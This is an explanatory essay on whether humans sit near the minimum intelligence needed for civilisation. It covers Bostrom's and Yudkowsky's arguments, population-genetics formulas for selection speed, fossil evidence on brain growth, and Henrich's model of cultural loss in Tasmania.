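# Evolution as a blind search process and whether humans sit near the minimum of general intelligence

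## The claim and the terms it uses

As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species to have built a technological civilisation, meaning a society with farming and cities, and later with science and industry. The brains that made this possible came from natural selection, which changes a species in small steps over many generations and has no foresight. Few people doubt that humans are the cleverest animals on Earth, but it is much less clear how they would compare with other species that might have evolved and built a civilisation.

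The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known answer in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, humans fill that place because they got there first, which doesn't mean they are especially well suited to it.

Mental ability in the human lineage rose over millions of years, but technology spread within a few thousand once people could build on one another's inventions. If a species needs a certain average level of ability to start a civilisation, a lineage that climbs slowly towards that level will start building one soon after reaching it. It will have cities and telescopes before its brains have had time to change much, so its average ability will still be barely above the minimum.

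Most people who repeat the near-minimum claim seem to mean that humans are only slightly above the level of intelligence that a technological civilisation requires. Taken literally, "stupidest possible" would put humans exactly at that minimum, but the argument does not depend on this, and Bostrom's sentence does not specify how far above the minimum humans are.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a paper on designing a thinking machine, described modern humans as the first primates to cross a "minimum line" that supports rapid cultural growth. The paper argues that people find human-level intelligence around them because humans are the first minds able to ask about it, which would be true whether or not the human level was a good one. It adds that if intelligence has basic design limits,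 it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to fall at the human level.

Much of the later discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. *Humans are not automatically strategic*, a post there by Anna Salamon (2010), used a version of the idea to explain why people seldom ask how they would know if they had reached their stated goals, or test whether their methods work. One example is an aspiring comedian who decides to train by watching old Garfield cartoons. Salamon's main explanation was that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence", with perhaps one person in twenty able to see the use of better habits once someone points them out.

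Two years later, Douglas Reay asked the question directly in *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012), crediting a form of the idea to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. In Gwern's version, if civilisation could have arisen when humans had a lower IQ, people would now be facing the same problems with less intelligence. Reay added that the many hard problems in civilised life are unsurprising, because a species that could solve them easily would probably have founded its civilisation earlier. He did not consider this settled, and went on to ask how much, if at all, the timing of the first cities had depended on IQ.

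Bostrom's wording became standard after 2014. By 2025, people in online debates were writing that, "as the saying goes," humans are the stupidest thing that could have taken off, or they would have taken off sooner.

These versions are slightly different claims. Yudkowsky's threshold is for rapid cultural growth, which might have begun tens of thousands of years before the first city. Bostrom's is for starting a technological civilisation. Salamon's is for general intelligence itself, and the evidence offered for it is how badly individuals plan. A species could be far above one of these thresholds and barely above another, so the three writers agree less than their shared phrasing suggests.

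### Terms

Members of a species differ from one another, and parents pass some of those differences, called heritable variation, to their offspring through their genes. In natural selection, a gene variant becomes more common because its carriers leave more surviving offspring than the carriers of another variant. The process is blind in the sense that only a variant's present effects influence whether it spreads. A variant that would be useful in a thousand years, in combination with others that do not exist yet, does not spread any faster now because of that. The natural unit of time for this process is the generation, the average age of parents when their children are born, which is roughly 25 years in humans.

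The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely a population spreads around its average. IQ tests are designed to have an average of 100 and an SD of 15 points, so a person with an IQ of 130 is two SDs above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 23 people in 1,000 score at least that high. If the whole population's scores fell by one SD, only one or two in 1,000 would still reach 130. A modest shift in the average therefore greatly changes the number of exceptional people, which could matter a lot if a civilisation depends on a few inventors.

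General intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones. *The Emergence of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, recounts the neurobiologist Horace Barlow's description of intelligence as making a guess that discovers some new underlying order. The word "new" helps separate ability from knowledge. A student today can learn in a year some mathematics that Archimedes never had, without being any cleverer than he was. In the same way, the difference between a hunter-gatherer band and a modern city could be entirely one of knowledge, so comparing what two societies have built does not by itself compare the intelligence of their members. IQ scores are a rough gauge of ability, and only for people now living or recently dead, since earlier people, such as the first farmers, were never tested.

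A threshold is the lowest average ability at which a species can reach a named outcome. The outcome has to be part of the definition because farming, cities and industrial science may well need different levels of ability. The average is a convenient way to describe a species. The average person need not be able to invent the plough, since a population with a given average also includes some people far above it.

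Two further quantities say how far past the threshold a species is when the outcome arrives. Overshoot is the distance between the species' average ability at that moment and the threshold. Delay is the time between the species crossing the threshold and the outcome arriving. If the average keeps rising at a steady rate after the crossing, the two are related simply:

overshoot = rise per generation × number of generations of delay

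At the same rate of evolution, a species could be near the minimum or far above it when civilisation arrives, depending on how long after the crossing that happens. In an invented example, the species' average rises by a thousandth of an SD per generation. If civilisation arrives 400 generations after the crossing, or about 10,000 years, the overshoot is 0.4 SDs, which is 6 points on the IQ scale. If it arrives after 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years, the overshoot is 4 SDs, or 60 points, and an average member of the species would be as able as roughly the top one in 30,000 of its ancestors at the crossing.

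So the near-minimum claim holds only if the delay multiplied by the rate at which ability rose is small. The delay starts when a species could first have built a civilisation, not when it began to build one. A civilisation might go from first farm to first factory in 10,000 years, but if its founders' ancestors were capable of farming long before that, the delay is much longer than 10,000 years. If ability stopped rising soon after the species became capable of civilisation, however, even a long delay would add little.

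### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of how clever humans are tend to slide between three claims:

- Humans are near the minimum for a technological civilisation.
- Evolution cannot take any species much further than humans have come.
- Intelligence much higher than the human level is possible.

None of them implies either of the others. For example, a species might found its civilisation just after crossing the threshold, when it is still near the minimum. If its cleverer members then kept having more children than the rest for another million years, it would end up far above the minimum.

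In another hypothetical world, every species stops gaining ability at about the same level, because a larger brain would use more food than it helped the species get. One species reaches that level during an ice age, when farming is impossible, and stays there for a very long time. When the ice melts, the species builds cities, which a much less intelligent species could also have built in that climate. Evolution has gone as far as it can in this world, and the species is far above the minimum.

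Whether much higher intelligence is possible is also a separate question. If engineers could build a machine that out-thought any brain, that would not show how much ability the first cities needed or whether natural selection had stalled. Humans could also be only just over the threshold even if the laws of nature allowed no mind to be much cleverer than a person. In that case, evolution could not raise intelligence much further, and there would be almost no headroom, meaning distance between human ability and the highest possible ability.

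Anything evolution can produce is possible, so someone who thinks evolution could take a species much further must accept that much higher intelligence is possible.

Writers combine the claims in different ways. Bostrom places humans near the minimum and also sees no reason to suppose that *Homo sapiens* has reached the peak of what a biological system can attain. The Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* argues that because humans have roughly the minimum intelligence for a civilisation, they are probably well below the physical maximum. This inference needs a further premise, which the post supplies, that the minimum for civilisation and the maximum under the laws of physics are unlikely to coincide. That premise is Yudkowsky's coincidence argument again.

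James Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, is the clearest example of the view that evolution cannot produce intelligence greater than ours. Miles argues that once a species has language and lives in very large groups held together by culture, natural selection no longer pushes it to become cleverer, so human-type intelligence is the highest that can arise naturally. Because this argument is about selection pressure, it does not limit what people might design.

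A limit on brains also differs from a limit on minds. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that adding neurons, or speeding up their signals, would soon run into physical limits set by the noisy chemistry of neurons. Those limits would restrict birds and porpoises as much as people. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written against AI sceptics such as Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel, accepts that trade-offs constrain human thinking but argues that they do not carry over to machines. One could agree with both, so "much higher intelligence is possible" is two claims, one about brains and one about minds of any kind, and a person may reasonably accept only the second.

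### Why people care about the answer

Most writers who raise the question are interested in machine intelligence. If the human level is just where civilisation happened to begin, there is no particular reason to expect machines to slow down or stop there. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in 2002, arguing that to expect AI to reach the human level and then halt would be to treat humans as the measure of all minds. Bostrom argues that since blind evolution has produced human-level general intelligence at least once, human programmers guiding a search with foresight ought to achieve something similar far more efficiently. His argument does not depend on humans being near the minimum.

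In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, a modest gain in ability, in machines or in people, could have large effects.

The reason human ability is at its current level also matters for human enhancement. If civilisation arose before selection had finished raising that level, genetic engineering or devices connected to the brain might supply improvements that evolution had no time to make. Alternatively, ability may have stopped rising because more of it did more harm than good. According to Medical Xpress (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked enthusiasts for cognition-enhancing drugs why people are not already smarter if being smarter is so useful. They answered that any gain in thinking ability is likely to bring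 problems with it.

Yudkowsky (1996) had already stated a similar rule in *Algernon's Law*, which held that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage, since selection would otherwise have made the change already. This is consistent with the 2002 paper if selection has used up the easy gains but has not had time for the complicated ones. "Disadvantage" here means fewer surviving descendants. A change that required extra food, for instance, could have been ruinous in the Stone Age but trivial now.

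Expectations about alien life depend on the answer as well. *The Astrobiological Cat*, in Philosophy Now, describes an old disagreement over whether to expect intelligent aliens at all. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that nature favours intelligence and that the galaxy must hold other civilisations, while the biologist Ernst Mayr thought human-type intelligence so rare that a search for signals would probably find nothing. The near-minimum claim is about how clever such aliens would be, and leaves open how many there are. If the reasoning behind it is right, it should apply on any planet where ability evolves slowly and technology spreads fast, so a newly civilised species there would be only just clever enough to build a civilisation. An older civilisation might have become cleverer by redesigning itself or by continuing to evolve. Miles rules out continued evolution and expects aliens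 to have an average IQ of about 100, however advanced their technology.

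## How natural selection searches and how fast it moves

How slowly ability evolves depends on where new gene variants come from and on how fast selection can spread the useful ones.

New variants begin as mutations, which are copying errors in DNA that arise regardless of what an animal needs. Mutations for thicker fur don't become more common in cold winters, nor do mutations for cleverness when animals face hard problems. Selection acts only on present effects, so a variant that leaves its carriers with fewer offspring gets rarer, even if it would have been the first part of a very useful organ.

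Natural selection is blind but not random. Mutations are random with respect to need, but a useful variant tends to help its carriers in every generation, so selection keeps pushing in one direction while conditions stay the same. An eye is very unlikely to appear through a single mutation, but a lineage can evolve one by keeping each slight improvement in vision and adding to it through later mutations.

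Engineers can plan ahead. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, making some parts in anticipation of others. The programmer can then post the code online for strangers to copy. A gene variant spreads only through the descendants of the individual in which it arose, so an improvement in snake venom does not help foxes.

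### How one new variant spreads

Suppose that a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage s, meaning that they leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers. If s is 0.03, carriers have 103 offspring for every 100 that the others have. In a large population of N individuals, two standard formulas describe the mutation's prospects:

chance of fixation ≈ 2s

time to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N)/s generations

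Fixation means the variant has spread to every member of the population, and ln is the natural logarithm. The time applies only to variants that reach fixation.

Most useful mutations disappear because each starts as a single copy, and this would happen even in an infinitely large population. In a population of stable size, a gene copy leaves one copy in the next generation on average, but about 37% of copies leave none. A 3% advantage lowers that figure only to about 36%. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, attribute the low chance of fixation to these first few generations, when accidents can easily remove the few carriers.

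The 2s comes from an equation for p, the chance that the descendants of one copy survive indefinitely. They die out only if the line from every copy in the next generation dies out, so 1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p). When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* is one of several works that check the rule by simulation.

 

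Each run of that paper's simulation started with a single copy of the variant in a population of 250,000 and continued until the variant had either vanished or spread to everyone. Over 200,000 runs for each value of s, the share in which it spread to everyone matched 2s for small advantages and fell below 2s for large ones.

Once a variant has survived its first generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation. Going from one copy to half the population takes roughly ln(N)/s generations. Going from half to nearly everyone takes as long again, because the remaining non-carriers decline at the same rate, so the total is roughly 2 ln(N)/s. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives the same expression for a rise from a single copy to all but one.

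For a population of 500,000 and a generation of 25 years, the formulas give these results:

| Advantage | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years to fixation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (s = 0.03) | 6% | about 875 | about 22,000 |
| 1% (s = 0.01) | 2% | about 2,600 | about 66,000 |
| 0.1% (s = 0.001) | 0.2% | about 26,000 | about 660,000 |

Even 3% is a large advantage for a single mutation. Population size has little effect on the time such a mutation takes to spread, which would still be 768 generations with 100,000 individuals.

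Nearly all mutations that confer a small advantage disappear. When the advantage is 0.1%, about 499 of every 500 are lost. The same mutation can occur again, but if copying errors change a given DNA letter once in 100 million copies, the rate that Read the Sequences uses, it will occur only about once every 200 generations in a population of 500,000. The average wait for one that spreads through the population would then be 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years. Usually many different mutations could improve a trait, so a species need not wait for a particular one.

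The formulas are approximations. Joshi and colleagues note that a more exact chance of fixation is 2s × Ne/N, where Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. Ne is usually smaller than N, so biologists normally treat 2s as an upper limit. Joshi and colleagues found that the chance can exceed 2s for variants that enlarge the whole population, including non-carriers, because early growth protects the first few copies. A mental ability that helped someone find food for a whole band might be an example, although their model is not about intelligence.

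Useful variants can also interfere with each other. If two arise on different copies of the same chromosome, they compete until recombination, the shuffling of chromosome segments between generations, puts both on one copy. In Stephan's model, this interference is greatest if the second variant appears when fewer than a tenth of the population carry the first.

### Traits shaped by many genes

Intelligence depends on a great many variants, most of them with tiny effects. Selection can raise the average by making many of these slightly more common at once, without any of them reaching fixation. A population therefore does not have to wait 22,000 years for its average ability to change. For traits of this kind, geneticists use the breeder's equation:

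R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the individuals that become parents minus the average for the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the added-up effects of gene variants. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

The Macmillan textbook chapter *Genetically Variable Traits Change in Response to Selection* gives the example of a dairy herd that averages 80 litres of milk. A farmer who breeds only from cows that average 120 litres has a selection differential of 40 litres. If the heritability (h²) were 0.5, the response would be 20 litres, so the daughters would average 100. They do not reach 120 because some of their mothers' advantage came from good feed or luck, which daughters do not inherit. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives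 the equation from the resemblance between parents and offspring, since a child's expected distance from the population average is h² times that of its parents.

Farmers can make S large by refusing to breed from most of the herd. In the wild, an animal's number of offspring depends on disease, accidents, strength and much else, so parents differ only slightly from the rest in any one trait. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra SD of ability brings 2% more surviving children. The parents' average, weighted by number of surviving children, is then 0.02 SDs above the population's. With a heritability of 0.5, the population's average rises by 0.01 SDs in a generation, or 0.15 IQ points.

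At that pace, a rise of a full SD would take 100 generations, or 2,500 years. Small steps can therefore add up quickly by the standards of prehistory if selection keeps acting in the same direction. The near-minimum claim can be true only if the delay before civilisation was short or selection for ability was weak or intermittent.

Some traits can respond much faster. A textbook excerpt published by NCSE, an American organisation that promotes evolution education, gives heritabilities of about 0.65 for beak length and up to 0.90 for beak depth in a population of Galápagos finches. Their beaks could therefore change rapidly under strong selection. The equation is less dependable over long periods. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a genetics textbook chapter, describes the response to one generation of selection as reasonably predictable, but the response over many generations as much less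 so, because selection changes how common the variants are and therefore the amount of heritable variation.

### Dependent steps and local peaks

Both methods assume that a variant is useful when it appears, but many are useful only in combination with others. Suppose that variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have variant A. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, that chance is 10%. A variant C that requires both A and B is unlikely to spread until both are common.

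This serial dependence limits how fast a complicated organ can evolve. In a population of 500,000, three independent variants with 5% advantages could all spread through the population at the same time, in about 525 generations. If each variant depends on the one before, they need up to about 1,575 generations, or nearly 40,000 years, even if every mutation appears as soon as it becomes useful. Stronger selection shortens each step but doesn't remove the dependence between them.

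Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with adjustments rather than a largely new organ, even though selection on brains was probably much stronger in the human lineage. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains this by the small number of generations separating the two species. There were only a few hundred thousand, which leaves little room for long chains of dependent steps.

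Selection cannot reach some designs, however long it continues. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which similar designs lie close together and better ones stand higher. Selection moves a population uphill. When every small change leads downhill, the population is on a local peak, and it will tend to stay there even if a much higher peak lies across a valley. Genetic drift can sometimes carry a small population across a shallow valley, but a deep one is a serious barrier.

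The freely rotating wheel is the standard example of a design that natural selection has difficulty reaching. Wheels are efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel, but biologists know of only three times that evolution has produced a fully rotating wheel. Wheels are hardest to evolve as organs that grow from tissue, because a half-formed wheel that cannot yet turn is unlikely to help an animal, and selection cannot favour it for what it might become. People can build a wheel because they already have the finished design in mind. There may likewise be better ways to organise a brain that no series of individually useful changes would reach.

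### Improvements too small for selection

Each generation carries only a sample of its parents' genes, so variants become more common or rarer partly by chance. Geneticists call this genetic drift, and it is strongest in small populations. When a variant's advantage is well below about 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, drift overwhelms selection, and the variant is almost as likely to spread through the whole population as one with no effect. *GTDrift*, a paper on drift across species, calls this limit on the efficiency of selection the drift barrier.

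*Evolving a Field*, a 2026 review of theories of human evolution, assumes an effective population of 5,000 for human ancestors. That would put the barrier at about one extra offspring per 10,000. A mutation that made its carriers very slightly better at remembering where to find water could easily fall below it, and would then be as likely to disappear as a useless one.

When many genes shape a trait, the barrier can leave the trait's average short of the optimum. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (Lynch and Menor, 2025) modelled traits with up to 10,000 sites in the genome that could each raise or lower the trait. When mutations lowered the trait more often than they raised it, the population could settle well short of the optimum, at a distance that depended on its effective size. Without that bias, the population wandered around the optimum, and over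 a wide range of conditions a population 100 times larger stayed about ten times closer to it.

The model leaves out most of the gene shuffling in sexual reproduction, so its numbers do not apply directly to humans. Still, a species' average intelligence could stop rising while improvements remained possible, even if more intelligence always helped and a larger brain had no drawbacks.

### Did returns diminish in the human lineage?

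Yudkowsky's 2013 paper also asks whether each further gain in ability required more selection as human ancestors became cleverer. If so, humans may be near the limit of what evolution could produce. Yudkowsky sees no sign that the required selection increased. *Homo erectus*, which lived from about two million years ago, had a larger brain than the earlier *Australopithecus*, and the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that three examples from the fossil record are weak evidence, but adds that brain sizes, tools and traces of campfires seem to show steady or accelerating progress.

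He also argues that diminishing returns would have given other species time to catch up. Chimpanzees should have reached simple speech while human ancestors were struggling to get from simple speech to full grammar. He would expect diminishing returns to produce the pattern seen in poisonous species, which are numerous and include none far ahead of the rest. The argument is weakened by the possibility that chimpanzees never faced much selection for language. Humans were also not always so far ahead. Neanderthals, who died out around 40,000 years ago, had brains about as large as ours, so extinction accounts for some of today's gap.

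#### What the fossils measure

The main problem with the straight line is that skulls show brain volume, which is an uncertain guide to ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that made sophisticated tools although its brain was around 430 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the modern human size. If each extra cubic centimetre added less ability than the last, ability would have grown more and more slowly while volume rose steadily.

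The evidence from tools is mixed. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports that the length of cutting edge people got from a given weight of stone rose sharply until the Middle Palaeolithic, which began roughly 300,000 years ago, and then levelled off. That would suggest diminishing returns, but the number of steps in making a tool was almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and rose afterwards, which would suggest acceleration.

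Even brain volume did not grow steadily. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined fourteen studies into a series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years. Brains grew from about 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with long periods of little change before each. An observer 800,000 years ago might have wrongly concluded that brain growth had reached its limit.

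Over the whole series, volume grew by only about 0.0001 SDs per generation, or 0.04 SDs in 10,000 years. Gingerich estimates that volume typically changed by about 0.15 SDs from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times as much. If these changes had all gone in the same direction, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations. Gingerich extrapolated this estimate from much longer intervals, but it suggests that most short-term changes cancelled out and that selection could have moved much faster than it did.

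Very weak selection would have been enough to produce the long-run growth in brain size. *Evolving a Field* puts the required strength at about 0.01, which means an individual with a brain 10% larger than average would have about 0.1% more offspring. Its tests indicate that drift alone would be unlikely to produce so much growth.

#### Whether selection grew stronger

If selection was also getting stronger, faster brain growth is not evidence that each unit of selection kept adding as much as before. In a hypothetical case, one unit of selection adds 100 cubic centimetres to the brain in the first million years, and two units add 150 in the next million. Growth speeds up, but the return per unit falls from 100 to 75 cubic centimetres.

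There is some reason to think that selection grew stronger. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size and for how the species were related. Brains grew within individual species, and faster in the later ones, which the researchers consider consistent with feedback between brain size and culture, technology or language. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that processes within species did not drive the trend, because there were repeated periods of little change. The analysis by Püschel and colleagues is more convincing on this point because it separates growth within a species from differences between species. Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest that each solution human ancestors found helped create the next, larger problem, so the pressure on them kept increasing.

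Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly increased, but argues that the fixation formulas limit how far returns could have fallen. A mutation with a tiny advantage rarely spreads, and takes a very long time when it does. Since human brains did change, the mutations responsible must have brought worthwhile advantages. If selection also increased greatly, he expects the mental gap between humans and chimpanzees to be very large.

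However, the formulas directly limit only how small a mutation's gain in offspring can be, not its gain in ability. If the same improvement in thinking brought more extra children as culture grew richer, mutations could keep spreading even as each one improved thinking by less. Yudkowsky recognises this possibility, giving runaway sexual selection as an example, but thinks that finding diminishing returns requires a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence. That seems too strong, because feedback between brains and culture is a common explanation for brain growth and could have the same effect.

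Selection may not have favoured larger brains themselves. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven human and pre-human species. In the model, brains expand because the genes that enlarge them also affect the development of ovarian follicles, which matter for fertility. This happens when individuals face a challenging environment and seem to have cumulative culture. If the model is right, the rate at which brains expanded is a poor measure of how much cleverness helped survival and reproduction.

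The fossil record therefore shows no clear sign that evolution was running out of improvements, but it cannot rule out that each improvement added less ability than the one before.

#### From evolution to engineering

Yudkowsky expects any given improvement in intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan around obstacles that stop selection. He says that if people took eighty years to build a machine as able as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to modern humans, and even humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture.

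The prediction assumes that the stages evolution completed relatively quickly will also be relatively quick for engineers. Yudkowsky concedes that this assumption could be wrong, but considers that unlikely without specific evidence. Some caution is warranted because a problem's difficulty can differ enormously between evolution and engineering. People make wheels easily, for example, but evolution almost never produced one.

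## What counts as the threshold, and whether it belongs to brains or to groups

When a species crossed the threshold depends on which outcome defines it, and writers often leave that outcome vague. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that beings like us are probably rare in the universe. Mills, Macalady and colleagues point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) that Carter referred interchangeably to the emergence of civilisation, intelligent observers and intelligent life, although the first humans lived long before the first scientific civilisation. Some later authors count a species as intelligent only if it builds radio telescopes, which nobody did before the twentieth century.

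There are at least four candidates for the outcome:

- Language, in which speakers combine words to express new thoughts.
- Cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one individual could invent.
- Farming and cities, which began within roughly the last 12,000 years.
- Science and industry, which are a few centuries old.

The first two may have developed together, and nobody knows exactly when. The near-minimum claim is usually about the last two, but much of the reasoning behind it concerns the first two.

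### Three hard cases

Neanderthals never farmed, but they may still have been above the threshold for farming. *On the antiquity of language* suggests that their technology was relatively simple because their populations were small and unstable. Neanderthals in Europe were about a tenth as numerous as the modern humans who came after them, and local groups repeatedly died out, which would have made complicated skills hard to keep. If a larger Neanderthal population could have learned to farm in a warmer climate, Neanderthals were above the threshold too, and modern humans were above it by at least any advantage they had over Neanderthals. The answer may be different for language. If Neanderthals had it, the common ancestor of both species probably did as well, and humans have had several hundred thousand years to move beyond the minimum for language.

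The hunter-gatherers of 50,000 years ago almost certainly had cumulative culture, so humans have had at least 2,000 generations to rise above the threshold for it. It is less clear whether those people could have farmed. Archaeologists see a change in African tools and ornaments around then, which some attribute to better brains and others to larger populations. But the archaeologist Richard Klein and colleagues found no link between population size and this change. If brains did improve then, the species may have become capable of farming only shortly before it farmed. If brains were already good enough, the delay before farming was at least 38,000 years.

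A child raised without language is a harder case because the child has the same kind of brain as everyone else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Such a child might fall short of all four outcomes. This would not bring the species closer to the minimum, because a threshold concerns the average member of a species living in its usual way. The case does suggest that a person's ability to solve problems comes partly from other people, so a test of one person also measures the group that raised them.

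### Learning from others

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is closely associated with the view that humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from one another. Hardly anyone could invent a bow or a kayak alone, but people can copy the best bow-maker they know and occasionally improve the design. On this view, a species could cross the threshold for civilisation without any change in its brains if its population grew or its groups had more contact with each other.

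Herrmann and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years from starting school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

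| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special social skills, which let young children absorb what their group knows. The rest of the adult advantage would then come largely from culture.

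The physical result is weaker evidence than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains were still growing, so humans' later lead in physical reasoning could come from brain growth as well as culture. The children also did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes, such as using a noise to locate a reward. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

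It is also unclear how well the tasks separate species of different ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored about as well on them as the apes had. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Tasks on which monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees do about equally well could easily miss a difference between chimpanzees and children. The gap in learning from a demonstration is much harder to explain away, although each participant had only three trials.

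### How numbers could replace ability

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives a mathematical model of how a group gains or loses a skill. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most do worse than that expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill then changes each generation by:

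change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people learning from the same pool of experts. The typical copying loss, α, is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, and β measures how much learners' results vary. The second term is the expected lead of the best learner over the most common result, which grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Skill increases only if this lead is greater than the loss, which requires:

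N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

The group needs about 1,670 learners to keep improving if the copying loss is 8β, but only about 620 if the loss is 7β. A modest improvement in copying therefore has the same effect as nearly tripling the population.

#### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut the island off from Australia. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had no bone tools, fishhooks, nets, spear-throwers or boomerangs, and they wore wallaby skins tied over their shoulders instead of fitted winter clothes. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then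 disappeared.

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians. He leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 800 learners for any one skill. With a copying loss of 8β, a pool of 4,000 learners would gain 0.87β per generation, but a pool of 800 would lose 0.74β. Easier skills could keep improving in the smaller pool, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

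A cold, wet climate doesn't seem to explain the simple toolkit. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. Making one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools.

The main critique is by Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. The other missing tools may never have reached the island. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder. The model predicts that a shrinking group loses its hardest skills first, so the loss of bone points does not fit it well.

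Henrich had already allowed that the Tasmanians might never have had some of the tools, but he found their absence just as puzzling. Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanians' boats seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming. Population estimates range from 800 to 20,000, according to Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*.

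Vaesen and colleagues also looked for studies of other societies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and found eight. Two, one of 10 societies in Oceania and the other of 45 small food-producing societies, found that larger populations had more complex technology. The other six found no such effect, and in four of these only the riskiness of the environment predicted how complex the tools were.

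Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that most of the negative studies had counted the wrong people. The theory depends on how many people share information, and a small group that trades and marries widely may belong to a very large pool. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can rarely measure contact between groups. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

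The critics had also objected that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best expert. Henrich and colleagues have the stronger argument here. If people copy the expert only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to avoid losing it stays the same. The effect disappears only if nobody ever copies the expert. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012), an earlier test by one of the critics, found that Henrich's model largely held under more cautious assumptions.

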